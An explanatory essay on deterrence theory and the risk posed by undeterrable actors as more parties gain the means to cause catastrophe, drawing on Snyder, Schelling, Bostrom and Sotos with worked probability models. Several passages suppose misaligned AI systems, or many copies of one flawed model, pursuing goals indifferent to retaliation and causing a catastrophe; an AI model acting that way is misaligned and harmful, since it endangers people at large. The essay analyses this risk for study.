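# Undeterrable actors: does deterrence fail when many parties can cause a catastrophe?

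## What makes an actor undeterrable, and what is the argument?

Deterrence means preventing someone from committing a harmful act by convincing them that it would leave them worse off. Governments have based their nuclear strategy on it since the early Cold War, and criminal law relied on it long before that. A threat of punishment works only on someone who has something to lose, believes they would lose it, and can expect a tolerable outcome if they hold back. If one of these conditions fails badly enough, no possible threat will stop them, and they are undeterrable with respect to that act.

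The danger from people who cannot be deterred depends on what they can do. Someone whom no prison sentence would keep from stabbing a stranger endangers a few people with a knife, but millions with a weapon that destroys a city. The more people who can get such a weapon, the likelier it is that one of them cannot be deterred. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known statement of this worry. The worry extends to AI systems, since a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, might have nothing to lose from retaliation.

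### Punishment and denial

In the traditional definition, by Alexander George and Richard Smoke, to deter an aggressor is to dissuade him from an action on the ground that its costs or risks outweigh its benefits (quoted in *Beyond deterrence*, a 2023 article on strategies of denial). A defender can do this by threatening retaliation that would outweigh anything the aggressor could win, or by making the attack look likely to fail. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder called these deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). The threat of prison deters burglars by punishment, and a good vault deters them by denial.

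Snyder also distinguished deterrence from defence. Deterrence works on an enemy's intentions, whereas defence reduces his capability to do damage. A thick vault door can do both, deterring a burglar who knows about it and keeping out one who doesn't. The difference matters for undeterrable actors, because a barrier can still stop someone it did not deter.

In *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, the Japanese strategist Aihito Yamashita compares the weaknesses of punishment and denial. A threat of punishment can promise enormous damage, but the defender may well be unwilling to carry it out, especially if the aggressor could strike back, so the probability of retaliation is generally low. Denial, which means resisting the attack on the spot, is far more probable but does less damage. The aggressor can also estimate that damage more easily,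 since much of the relevant information is public. Snyder conceded that no absolutely sharp line divides punishment from denial. An army that blocks an invasion, for example, also punishes the aggressor by killing its soldiers.

*Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* adds two mechanisms, entanglement and norms, to punishment and denial. Entanglement deters an attacker who depends on the thing he would damage, and norms deter him because an attack would damage his reputation. Neither requires anyone to retaliate. Both work only if the attacker cares about these consequences, so they offer little against someone who no longer cares about his own future.

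### When does an actor attack?

A simple inequality covers both of Snyder's kinds of deterrence. An actor attacks when

s·G − r·L > Q

Here s is the chance that the attack succeeds, G is what success is worth to the actor, r is the chance that someone retaliates, L is the loss that retaliation would inflict, and Q is the payoff he expects if he holds back. All five are the actor's own estimates and valuations, which may be badly wrong. Denial aims to lower s, and punishment aims to raise r and L.

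Yamashita reports a similar formula by Alexander George, in which deterrence is likely to succeed when p(C + R) > (1 − p)B, where p is the probability of retaliation, C and R are the aggressor's costs and risks, and B is his benefit. This formula assumes that the aggressor benefits only if there is no retaliation. That fits an invasion which a defender either resists or lets pass, but not a man who can destroy a city and be punished for it afterwards. Separate variables for s and r allow for this case. George's formula also has no term for Q, which is what distinguishes a desperate actor from everyone else.

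If s = 0.1, G = 100, r = 0.9, L = 50 and Q = 0, an attack has an expected gain of 10 and an expected loss of 45, for a net value of −35. Holding back is worth 0, so the actor holds back. Deterrence by punishment works here even though the possible gain is twice the possible loss. The next examples change one number at a time.

The desperate actor expects ruin if he does nothing, so Q = −40. The attack is still worth −35, which is better than waiting. The reckless actor fears retaliation as much as anyone but misjudges how likely it is. He believes that r = 0.1, so by his estimate the attack is worth 5. The apocalyptic actor wants mass destruction for its own sake, or is willing to die to cause it, so L = 0 and the attack is worth 10. An indifferent AI system gets the same numbers as the apocalyptic actor for a different reason. It need not want destruction, but the attack would serve some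 goal it has, and nothing the victims could do afterwards counts as a loss by the standard of that goal.

All four actors attack. The last column of the table shows the case where the defender keeps the threat unchanged and lowers s instead, so that each actor sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of success and an attempt costs 1 in money, effort or exposure.

| Actor | What differs | Attack | Hold back | Attack when s = 0.001 and the attempt costs 1 |
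|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | nothing | −35 | 0 | −45.9 |
| Desperate | Q = −40 | −35 | −40 | −45.9 |
| Reckless | believes r = 0.1 | 5 | 0 | −5.9 |
| Apocalyptic | L = 0 | 10 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Indifferent AI system | L = 0 | 10 | 0 | −0.9 |

Now everyone holds back. Denial can therefore deter actors whom punishment cannot. "Undeterrable" here means undeterrable by punishment, so something else might still stop an undeterrable actor.

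The margins in the last column differ between actors. The reckless and the desperate actor give up once s falls below 0.06, because fear of retaliation still helps to deter them. The apocalyptic actor and the AI system give up only when s falls below 0.01, because denial alone has to deter them. A defence that let through one attempt in thirty would therefore deter the first two but not the others. The 0.01 threshold depends on how much the actor values success and what an attempt costs. If the apocalyptic actor valued success at 10,000 instead of 100, he would try at anything better than one chance in ten thousand, and if attempts cost almost nothing he would try at even worse odds. An actor may also attack because he misjudges s, as the reckless one misjudges r, and whether he then does any harm depends on defence in Snyder's sense.

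If Q were −50, then by the inequality the desperate actor would attack even with no chance of success, because the attack would be worth −46 (45 for the expected retaliation and 1 for the attempt). This happens because the formula assumes that attacking cancels the ruin he was facing, when in reality a failed attack leaves him ruined. Suppose instead that only success saves him, and that ruin would already have taken 40 of the 50 that retaliation could take. If he succeeds, he has 100 less an expected 45 for retaliation, which is 55. If he fails, he has −40 less an expected 9, which is −49. With one chance in ten of success, the attack is worth −38.6, so he still narrowly prefers it to waiting, which is worth −40. But an attack with no chance of success is now always worse than waiting, since it adds retaliation to ruin and gains him nothing, so denial can deter him however bleak his position.

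### Undeterrable by which threat, and from which act?

None of the four is inherently undeterrable. The numbers in the inequality depend on the act, the threat and the moment, and a change in any of these can change whether he is deterred. For example, someone willing to die to kill a tyrant is usually not willing to die to rob a bank. The reckless actor would hold back if he thought retaliation more than 20 per cent likely, even if his estimate stayed below 0.9. The apocalyptic actor who is indifferent to his own death may care about his followers, his family or the survival of his cause, and in the example a credible threat to anything he values at 12 or more would be enough to deter him. Such a threat would help only if someone were able and willing to carry it out, which is why the definition refers to available threats.

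Strategists make the same point when they discuss tailoring deterrence to the opponent. A study from the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American research institute, argues that a deterrer has to understand how a particular opponent makes decisions in a particular confrontation, which can depend on religion, ideology, culture, geopolitical goals and perceptions of risk. On this view, a government that calls an enemy undeterrable may only have threatened the wrong thing.

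The desperate actor is the easiest to change, but not by threats. If someone raised Q from −40 to −30, for instance by offering him safe exile, the attack at −35 would no longer appeal to him. The economist Thomas Schelling argues in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) that an enemy needs some tolerable recourse, or he will react like "a trapped lion". A threat of massive destruction may deter him only if it comes with an implied promise not to destroy him if he complies. A deterrer who leaves out this promise lowers Q and can make an ordinary actor desperate. So the number of undeterrable actors depends partly on how others treat them.

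Irrationality is a separate matter, as Schelling argued. He wrote that decision-makers do not lie on a single scale from rational to irrational. One may have inconsistent values, another may calculate badly, a third may be unable to receive a message, and a government may act erratically just because its members want different things. Only some of these defects weaken a threat. Someone with bizarre values who calculates well will still respond to a threat against what he values. Bad calculation can even make a person too timid, if he overestimates the chance of retaliation.

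Schelling also reported, at second hand, that inmates of mental hospitals often seem to cultivate, deliberately or by instinct, attitudes that make them less susceptible to disciplinary threats and better able to coerce others. This is evidence that people whom a doctor has certified as irrational can grasp strategy, but it is poor evidence that threats work on them, because their strategy is to be hard to threaten. Earlier in the same book, Schelling says that madmen, like small children, often cannot be controlled by threats. We can reconcile the two passages by asking which capacity has failed. Schelling notes that a threat of mutual destruction is useless against an adversary too unintelligent to comprehend it, or too weak to enforce his will on the people he represents. The weak adversary may be perfectly sane, but his subordinates carry out the attack, and threats against him don't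 restrain them.

Irrational actors can therefore be deterrable, and being rational does not guarantee that an actor is. The desperate and apocalyptic actors in the example calculate correctly throughout. Schelling's examples also suggest that an actor can gain from a reputation for being undeterrable, so some who appear undeterrable will be bargaining. For example, a man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets ten dollars is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

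### "Easy nukes" and the apocalyptic residual

The fear that science might give humanity the means to destroy itself predates Bostrom's paper. A reference entry on the discussion forum LessWrong traces an early expression of it to Bertrand Russell, who asked the House of Lords in 1945 whether a scientific society could continue to exist or was bound to destroy itself. Russell was concerned with wars between states, and his remedy was to abolish war. Bostrom's thought experiment also starts from nuclear weapons but shifts the focus away from states.

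In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in a certain way. In his scenario, Szilard wants to keep the discovery secret, but he cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. Even if he wins over Einstein and then President Roosevelt, and the government shuts down nuclear physics outside secure facilities, the dismissed physicists wonder what the secret is and some of them work it out. Scientists in other countries find it independently. Governments cannot remove all metal, so they ban glass and seize batteries, enforcing the ban with summary executions, informants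 and raids on private homes. Many cities are still destroyed by nihilists, extortionists, people with a grievance and people who want to see what would happen. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, states collapse into civil wars fought with nuclear weapons.

How close we are to a world where many parties can cause a catastrophe depends partly on physics. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) points out that the energy in a bomb is cheap: a kilotonne's worth costs something like $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. The scarcity of fissile material has protected cities, and Nielsen sees no reason why every future weapon should have a similar obstacle.

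Bostrom's argument that such an invention would devastate civilization depends on a claim about people. He calls it plausible that any randomly selected person has a small but appreciable chance of being motivated to trigger this kind of destruction, whether by hatred, revenge, delusion, an extortion plot or curiosity. He argues that for any act, however imprudent, immoral or self-defeating, the diversity of human character and circumstance means "there is some residual fraction of humans who would choose to take that action". He calls those who would act in ways that destroy civilization, even at great personal loss, the apocalyptic residual. If a technology is destructive enough, he argues, the existence of such people makes deterrence inadequate even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught. In the inequality, r then rises to 1 but L is zero, so their product is still zero.

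The claim is persuasive, since we know from crime reports that people do appalling things for almost no reason. Bostrom adds that the first attack would give other people the idea. He also points to malicious hackers, who show several of the same motives today, though he concedes that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would break into a city's computers.

Still, two steps in the argument are weaker than they look. First, human diversity guarantees at most that the fraction is above zero, and a fraction above zero may contain nobody. Bostrom calls one person in a million plausible as a lower bound, which comes to about 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, but one in a hundred billion comes to fewer than one person. Human diversity is consistent with either figure. Second, some people who would use an easy bomb could be deterred. An extortionist wants to live to collect,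 and someone who is merely curious presumably wants to be around to see the result, so certain capture and a severe penalty would put off many of them. Only those who would use the bomb whatever the threat are undeterrable.

### The argument in five premises

Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the world is vulnerable in this way, and his thought experiment assumes the most contentious parts. The general argument that follows covers states, groups and AI systems as well as individuals. A capable actor is any of these with the means to cause a catastrophe.

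1. **Growth:** The number of capable actors grows.
2. **Residual:** Some fraction of actors is undeterrable.
3. **No Filter:** Gaining the capability does not filter the undeterrable out.
4. **Independence:** The actors' choices are independent enough for the odds to add up.
5. **Sufficiency:** One undeterrable capable actor is enough.

Conclusion: sooner or later some capable actor will cause a catastrophe that no threat of punishment would have prevented.

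The conclusion applies only to deterrence by punishment. Someone who accepts all five premises can still hope to stop the attack by denial or defence, and Bostrom himself makes a case for much stronger preventive policing.

Growth matters more to the argument than it may seem. Bostrom remarks that a handful of actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would not be very alarming if only one in a million such actors would choose to. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and no non-state group is believed ever to have had them. Bostrom adds in a note that the number of individuals able to launch has at times been much larger than the number of states, because commanders delegated the authority and because officers without authority had physical access. Nielsen describes an opposing view, the Friendly World Hypothesis, that it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make civilization's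 end near-inevitable, even under today's loose governance. He does not assert it, but finds it a useful rival to compare with Bostrom's hypothesis, with a continuum of positions between the two.

"Residual" may mean that a fixed share of people are by nature permanently undeterrable, or that anyone has some small chance each year of falling into a state where threats fail. The second reading fits the inequality better, at least for the desperate, whose Q can change suddenly. The first may be closer for the apocalyptic. The distinction affects how the danger accumulates over time and what one could do about it, since a person's type is harder to change than his prospects.

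The easy-bomb story gives the least help with No Filter. In that story anyone can get glass and a battery, so everyone has the means. A real weapon of mass destruction takes money, colleagues, patience and usually a state, and these requirements may screen out reckless and suicidal people. International relations theory gives one reason to expect this of governments. Defense Priorities' *Grand strategy* (2025) argues, following Kenneth Waltz, that states which survive in a dangerous environment learn to value security above other goals. Such selection would make undeterrable actors rarer among those capable of causing a catastrophe than in the general population. But if many actors became capable, undeterrable ones would have to be very rare among them for deterrence to work.

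If each of many actors has some independent probability of acting alone, the probability that at least one of them acts tends towards certainty as their number grows. But their choices may be linked. Bostrom himself remarks on the first attack inspiring others, and a common cause such as a taboo could restrain everyone at once. Copies of one AI model would hardly be independent either. For a given risk per actor, linked choices make it less likely that anyone acts, but more likely that many do if anyone does.

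Sufficiency depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom defines the devastation of civilization as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. By that standard the easy-bomb world does not satisfy Sufficiency, because one bomb destroys one city and hundreds of people would have to act. Bostrom replies that they need not coordinate, and that among billions of people there would be hundreds who would act. A pathogen that could kill billions from a single release would satisfy Sufficiency. If the threshold were lower, such as the loss of one large city, a single easy bomb would be enough.

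## How does the danger grow with the number of capable actors?

Suppose that each capable actor has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe, and that none of them influences the others. A single actor then holds back with probability 1 − p, two actors both hold back with probability (1 − p)², and N actors all hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore

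1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1 per cent, nine actors (the current number of nuclear states) give a chance of 8.6 per cent. A hundred actors give 63 per cent, and a thousand give more than 99.99 per cent. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, and these results depend heavily on it.

| Chance per actor | 9 actors | 100 actors | 1,000 actors | 1 million actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.6% | 63% | over 99.99% | practically certain |
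| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 9.5% | 63% | practically certain |
| 1 in a million | 0.0009% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 63% |

The figure of 63 per cent appears in every row because the danger depends almost entirely on N·p, the expected number of actors who act. Whenever N·p is 1, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 per cent. When N·p is well below 1, the danger grows roughly in proportion to N. For example, if each actor has a 1 per cent chance of acting, going from nine actors to eighteen raises the danger from 8.6 to 16.5 per cent. When N·p is well above 1, catastrophe is already close to certain, so a few more actors add little to the danger.

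This is why Bostrom's one-in-a-million motive is not alarming among a handful of actors. With nine of them, the chance of an attack is about nine in a million. Among eight billion people, if their choices are independent, the number who act will almost surely be within a few hundred of the expected 8,000. Bostrom relies on this when he writes that the destruction of hundreds of cities in his easy-bomb world "almost follows from the law of large numbers". By that law, the share of a very large group who do something is close to each member's probability of doing it. About 693,000 people, each with a one-in-a-million chance of attacking, are enough for an even chance of at least one attack.

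Making undeterrable people rarer may therefore help less than one would hope. If we expect ten of them among the capable actors, halving their frequency lowers the chance that there is at least one from over 99.99 to 99.3 per cent. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion by considering how uncertain he is about the number of attackers it would take to devastate civilization with some future weapon. A weapon that lets an average person kill a million might about as easily let him kill a hundred million, or everyone, so Bostrom spreads his uncertainty evenly over several orders of magnitude. Halving the apocalyptic residual then prevents the devastation only if the number of attackers needed lies between half the old residual and the whole of it. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty covers four orders of magnitude, halving the residual removes 7 or 8 per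 cent of the risk. This agrees with Bostrom's own estimate of 5 or 10 per cent.

### Adding time: Sotos's model

So far each actor decides once. In reality someone who holds back this year may still act next year, so the danger accumulates. John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, modelled this in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019). He supposes that E entities are able to end civilization, that they act independently, and that each has the same annual hazard P, meaning the chance that it does so in any one year. Civilization then survives for y years with probability

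(1 − P)^(E·y)

Setting this to one half and solving for y gives the median lifespan, which for small P is about 0.7/(E·P). For a given P, the risk depends on the number of actors multiplied by the number of years, so a hundred actors over ten years are as dangerous as a thousand actors over one year.

Sotos offered the model as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no trace of alien civilizations although there ought to be many. The odds of survival halve with every median lifespan, so after 80 of them only about one civilization in 10^24 would be left. Cooper's *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) had already argued that every species able to build rockets will almost immediately use the same computers to reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry, and will destroy itself when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. Both explanations require the hazard,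 however high, to persist in practically every civilization until practically none is left, with no civilization finding a way to switch it off. The absence of visible civilizations does not confirm this, because we would see the same if they were rare in the first place.

To estimate E for our own civilization, Sotos used PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to count the people who had written at least five articles between 2008 and 2015 with "genetic techniques" as a major keyword. He found about 180,000 and used that number for the people who could create or copy a civilization-ending pathogen. He had to assume a value for P. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) uses one in a million a year, which he thinks is probably too low. With these inputs, the median lifespan of civilization is 3.8 years.

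He also considers the objection that knowledge is not enough and that the project would need a lot of money for staff and equipment. He then counts rich people and families instead, using the 2021 *Forbes* list.

| Who could do it | E | Median lifespan if P is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of $50 billion | about 24 | about 29,000 years |
| Holders of $10 billion | 228 | about 3,000 years |
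| Holders of $1 billion | 2,755 | 251 years |
| Authors of five or more articles on genetic techniques | about 180,000 | 3.8 years |

Sotos gives the last two lifespans, and the other two follow from his formula. For the same P, the lifespan ranges from 4 to 29,000 years, so the result depends mostly on who counts as capable. Publishing five articles on genetic techniques is weak evidence that a person could build a pathogen that ends civilization. Nobody knows whether such a pathogen is possible, though Sotos argues that one cannot rule it out.

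Eleven years have passed since the end of Sotos's count, so the short estimate can also be partly checked. If 180,000 people had each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a collapse every year since then, civilization would have had only a 14 per cent chance of surviving until now. Its survival is evidence against those figures, though not as strong as 14 per cent suggests, because after a collapse there would probably be nobody left to do the calculation.

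The main purpose of Sotos's 2021 paper was to compare these people with a superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains. He treats it as one more entity able to end civilization. If it has the same hazard as each of 3,000 molecular biologists, adding it to them shortens civilization's median lifespan of 231 years by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, it shortens the median lifespan by less than seven hours. He then assumes a far more dangerous system, with a hazard of 5 per cent a year, equal to the combined hazard of 50,000 people at one in a million each. Even so, he concludes that people using specialised software pose the greater and nearer danger.

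That conclusion depends on his high estimate of E, because a single very dangerous actor makes little difference only when catastrophe is already likely to come soon. Adding a system with a 5 per cent hazard to 180,000 capable people would cut the median from 3.8 years to 3, but adding it to 3,000 would cut the median from 231 years to about 13.

Sotos also concludes from the formula that the technology with the most potential users dominates the total risk. He estimates that two people could start a global catastrophe with nuclear weapons, and many thousands with biotechnology. But the total depends on P as well as E. Two leaders with an annual hazard of 1 per cent each are as dangerous as 20,000 scientists with an annual hazard of one in a million each. Bostrom's paper gives a reason to expect P to be higher for leaders, because a leader might launch a first strike from ordinary motives,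 such as fear of being struck first, whereas nobody with ordinary motives would release a doomsday pathogen.

His model also holds E, the number of capable people, constant, although the worry is that it will grow. If it started at 3,000 and doubled every seven years, the median lifespan would be about 32 years instead of 231. Suppose instead that the total annual risk starts at 1 per cent and falls by a twentieth each year, as defences improve or access tightens. The yearly risks then add up to only about 20 per cent, and civilization has an 82 per cent chance of never suffering the catastrophe. So a positive risk every year makes a catastrophe certain "sooner or later" only if the yearly risks add up without limit, which they do if they stay constant or grow.

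### Does a quiet decade tell us anything?

Sotos's annual hazard matches the reading of Residual on which anyone may become undeterrable in any year. If undeterrability is permanent instead, the danger builds up differently. If 100 actors each have a 1 per cent chance of being permanently undeterrable, and the undeterrable ones attack as soon as they can, there is a 37 per cent chance that none is undeterrable and these actors never cause a catastrophe. With an annual hazard of 1 per cent per actor, the chance of no catastrophe is also 37 per cent after one year, but it falls to 13 per cent after two years and 0.004 per cent after ten.

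Undeterrable actors need not attack at once. Suppose each has a 20 per cent chance of attacking in any given year. The risk from the group is then 18 per cent in the first year. After ten years without an attack, the risk in the eleventh year is only about 2 per cent, because most undeterrable actors would already have attacked. Under Sotos's constant annual hazard, the eleventh year is as dangerous as the first, so a long peace is reassuring only to the extent that people's types, deterrable or undeterrable, are fixed.

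Even then it is reassuring only about the actors who were there all along. If ten new actors gained the capability every year, each with a 1 per cent chance of being undeterrable, there would be a 9.6 per cent chance every year, indefinitely, that at least one of the newcomers was undeterrable. New actors can also appear without any new state or group gaining the capability. A country's nuclear arsenal passes from one leader to the next, and if undeterrability belongs to the leader, each successor brings a new chance of it. Nine nuclear states that changed leaders every ten years would have 72 leaders in 80 years. At 1 per cent each, the chance that at least one was undeterrable would be 52 per cent, compared with 8.6 per cent if undeterrability belonged to the state and never changed.

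*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence, describes the same pattern for AI. It argues that the risks are "not one-shot" because developers and governments might prevent catastrophic misuse for some time, but it could still happen later when the AI systems, the institutions or the relevant actors change. In the model, a fixed type belongs to a particular system in a particular setting, so changing either one means drawing a new type.

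### Uncertainty about p

Nobody knows p, and the records of terrorism and mass murder are consistent with a wide range of values. Whether we can safely replace p with its average depends on what we are uncertain about.

Suppose first that the actors differ in a known way. Of 100 actors, 50 have no chance of acting and 50 have a 2 per cent chance. The probability that none of them acts is 0.98^50, or 36.4 per cent, against 36.6 per cent if all 100 have the average chance of 1 per cent. Spreading the danger unevenly makes survival slightly less likely, because 1.00 × 0.98 is less than 0.99 × 0.99. The gap widens when one actor is much more dangerous than the rest. When Sotos gives one of his 2,755 billionaires a 15 per cent annual hazard and leaves the others at one in a million, he gets a median lifespan of 4.2 years. It would be 4.5 years if they all shared the same total hazard equally.

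In an appendix, Sotos shows that one can usually ignore this difference. As long as no entity has a hazard above about 10 per cent, the simple formula still works, with an entity three times as dangerous as the others counting as three ordinary entities.

Now suppose instead that all 100 actors have the same p, but we do not know whether it is 0 or 2 per cent and consider both equally likely. The chance of a catastrophe is zero in the first case and 87 per cent in the second. The average is 43 per cent, well below the 63 per cent for a known p of 1 per cent. The effect is now in the other direction, and it is large because the actors are either all dangerous or all harmless. With 1,000 actors the chance would be 50 per cent instead of over 99.99 per cent, and adding more actors could not raise it above 50. The chance approaches 100 per cent as N grows only if we are certain that p is above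 zero.

The difference is greatest for predictions as confident as Sotos's. Suppose that, for his 180,000 people, P is equally likely to be one in a million, one in a hundred million or one in ten billion. Civilization's chance of surviving a century is practically zero at the first value, 84 per cent at the second and 99.8 per cent at the third, for an average of 61 per cent. Putting the average of the three values of P into Sotos's formula gives 0.2 per cent.

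People differ in how dangerous they are, and we also do not know how dangerous they are on average. Our uncertainty about the average matters more here because it spans several orders of magnitude and applies to everyone at once. It lowers the estimated risk, but a 39 per cent chance of collapse within a century would still be an emergency. For small groups, it barely changes the result. If nine actors each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 8.6 per cent. If it is equally likely that all nine have no chance or that all nine have a 2 per cent chance, the total risk is 8.3 per cent.

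### Copies, imitators and common mistakes

The actors may also be linked more directly than by our ignorance. AI agents are the clearest case, because a developer can run many copies of one model. Suppose that 100 agents are copies of five models, 20 of each, and that copies of the same model always behave alike. If each model independently has a 1 per cent chance of being one that would cause a catastrophe, the chance that at least one agent does so is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9 per cent. If all 100 agents were independent, each with the same 1 per cent chance, it would be 63 per cent. But when one of the five models does act, all 20 of its copies act. On average, one agent in the hundred acts in both cases, so copying makes the harmful events rarer but larger.

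Whether copying makes a catastrophe less likely depends on how many agents it takes to cause one. If one is enough, copying cuts the probability by more than nine tenths. If 20 agents must act at the same time, the probability is below one in 10^19 for a hundred independent agents, but still 4.9 per cent for the copies.

Copies of a model do not always behave alike, since they receive different instructions and meet different situations. In an intermediate case, each model has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned, and each copy of a misaligned model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance per agent is still 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one of the hundred agents causes a catastrophe is now 37 per cent. The 4.9 per cent figure is therefore a lower limit for five unrelated models, and fairly small differences between copies move the result a long way back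 towards 63 per cent.

It also covers only one generation of models. If developers replaced all five models every year, and each new one had its own 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the risk over ten years would be 39 per cent. On the other hand, similar training could give all five models the same flaw. In the extreme case, the five would in effect be one model with a 1 per cent risk, and all 100 agents would act together if it were flawed.

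People imitate one another, even though they are not copies. Bostrom observes that a first attack would give other people the idea. Such imitation cannot change the chance of a first attack, but it raises the number of attacks that follow, which matters when a single attack would not devastate civilization. A shared taboo can prevent the first attack as well as later ones, but if it breaks, everyone it restrained becomes more dangerous at once.

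Danger can grow with the number of actors even if none of them has bad motives. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider agents who all care only about the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. If each relies on his own judgement of whether the step is wise, someone will take it more often than is best. Suppose releasing a technology would be disastrous, and each agent has an independent 5 per cent chance of mistakenly thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one releases it is 5 per cent with one agent, 40 per cent with ten and 92 per cent with fifty. Threats may not help much, since a person convinced that he is saving lives might accept prison for it. Shared evidence weakens the effect, because agents who all read the same warnings tend to be right or wrong together.

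### From motive to catastrophe

An undeterrable actor causes a catastrophe only if he tries to and succeeds. Suppose that 1 per cent of capable actors are undeterrable, that 10 per cent of these try, and that 20 per cent of those who try succeed. The chance per capable actor is then 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02 per cent. With 100 capable actors the risk is 2 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if every undeterrable actor tried and succeeded. It would take 5,000 capable actors to bring the risk back to 63 per cent. Each percentage has to be a share of the group left by the previous step. If undeterrable actors are clumsier than others, the 20 per cent must be their own success rate, not the average one.

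The Harvard nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn built a model of this kind for nuclear terrorism in 2006. BASIC's *The P[b(j)] of Proliferation* reports that his example assumes two plausible terrorist groups, each with a 30 per cent chance of trying to acquire a bomb in any given year. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear weapons, puts the resulting risk of an attack at just over 3 per cent a year. The two groups together would make an average of 0.6 attempts a year, so roughly one attempt in eighteen would have to end in an explosion to produce that risk. In Sotos's model, the same risk would take more than 30,000 people, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Bunn needs only two groups because he counts only those that already want a bomb.

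The blog's author used Bunn's figure against a claim, then in circulation, that the risk was 20 per cent a year. He pointed out that 20 per cent a year compounds to nearly 90 per cent over ten years and 99 per cent over twenty. He would have put the probability about ten times lower because fissile material is so hard to get. No nuclear terrorist attack has occurred in the nineteen years since. The chance of that was between 1 and 2 per cent if the annual risk was 20 per cent, and 56 per cent if it was Bunn's 3 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against the 20 per cent claim, but it is compatible with Bunn's estimate and equally with a risk a hundred times smaller.

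A low chance of success also protects for less time if actors who fail can try again. Suppose each of the 100 actors independently has a 1 per cent chance of being permanently undeterrable, and each undeterrable actor has a 10 per cent chance of making an attempt each year and a 20 per cent chance of succeeding each time. The risk from all 100 is 2 per cent in the first year, 17 per cent over ten years and 47 per cent over fifty. In the long run it approaches 63 per cent, the chance that at least one of them is undeterrable. If the police instead catch everyone who fails, each undeterrable actor gets only one attempt and the total risk never exceeds 18 per cent, even though the threat of arrest deters none of them.

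## How many people and groups would cause mass destruction if they could?

Sotos had to assume his one-in-a-million hazard because nobody has counted the people who would use a weapon of mass destruction if they had one. Most people who say they want mass death have no means of causing it, and anyone with the means would have good reason to hide the wish. The evidence is therefore indirect, consisting of a few typologies, two well-documented groups that tried to cause mass death, and one profession whose members could kill hundreds of strangers on any working day.

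### Who would press the button?

Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, asks who would press a doomsday button if everyone on Earth had access to one. Someone who wanted to cause human extinction would have to accept his own death and also be what Torres calls omnicidal, meaning that he wants everyone else to die. Few people meet both conditions. Governments and political terrorists want to change the world and go on living in it, and even a suicide bomber usually dies so that his group can survive. In 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate, a UFO cult, killed themselves but harmed nobody else. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted a world war but expected its own members to survive it. Torres found no notable group that wanted everyone dead, itself included.

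Bostrom counts the death of 15 per cent of humanity as devastation, so the argument also covers people who want mass destruction short of extinction. Torres accepts that a person could cripple civilization without being suicidal or omnicidal. Torres's later chapter, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilization, triggering global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Someone with any of these aims could be dangerous enough, so there are probably more people to worry about than those who would press the doomsday button.

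Torres thinks that the most numerous type may be the lone actor with a private grievance, and gives the Columbine High School killers as an example. They shot 13 people dead in 1999, and their propane bombs, which failed, could have killed all 488 people in the cafeteria. Torres thinks they would plausibly have pressed a doomsday button. The bombs are good evidence that they were willing to kill hundreds of people at their own school, but it is a guess that they would have killed billions of strangers. Another of Torres's examples suggests that extreme rage can be limited to one town. After a zoning dispute, Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder, spent two hours demolishing buildings in his town with an armoured bulldozer. Residents who sympathised with him said he took care not to injure anyone.

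In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) think it almost certain that, among eight billion people, at least a handful would decide to exterminate humanity out of despair, delusion or some private system of belief. This repeats Bostrom's argument from human diversity and is no more precise about the number. Their argument about groups is more useful. At present, a lone individual would find it much harder to cause such harm than several people working together, who would usually have to share the motive. They identify three of the few ideologies that could supply it: the belief that a corrupt world must perish for a better one to begin, the belief that nature can flourish only without humans, and the philosophical view that preventing suffering matters above all else, which might justify ending all life. They know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted the third.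 They conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term.

People's statements about mass death are a poor guide to what they would do. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote the Finnish environmentalist Pentti Linkola, who said he would sacrifice himself without hesitation if he could press a button that killed millions. He lived to 87 with no record of attacking anyone. He may have been exaggerating, or he may only have lacked the means. RISE, a Chicago group of the 1970s, went further than talk. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, it sought to destroy humanity and repopulate the Earth with environmentally conscious revolutionaries. The same article calls such motives "by no means common among terrorists".

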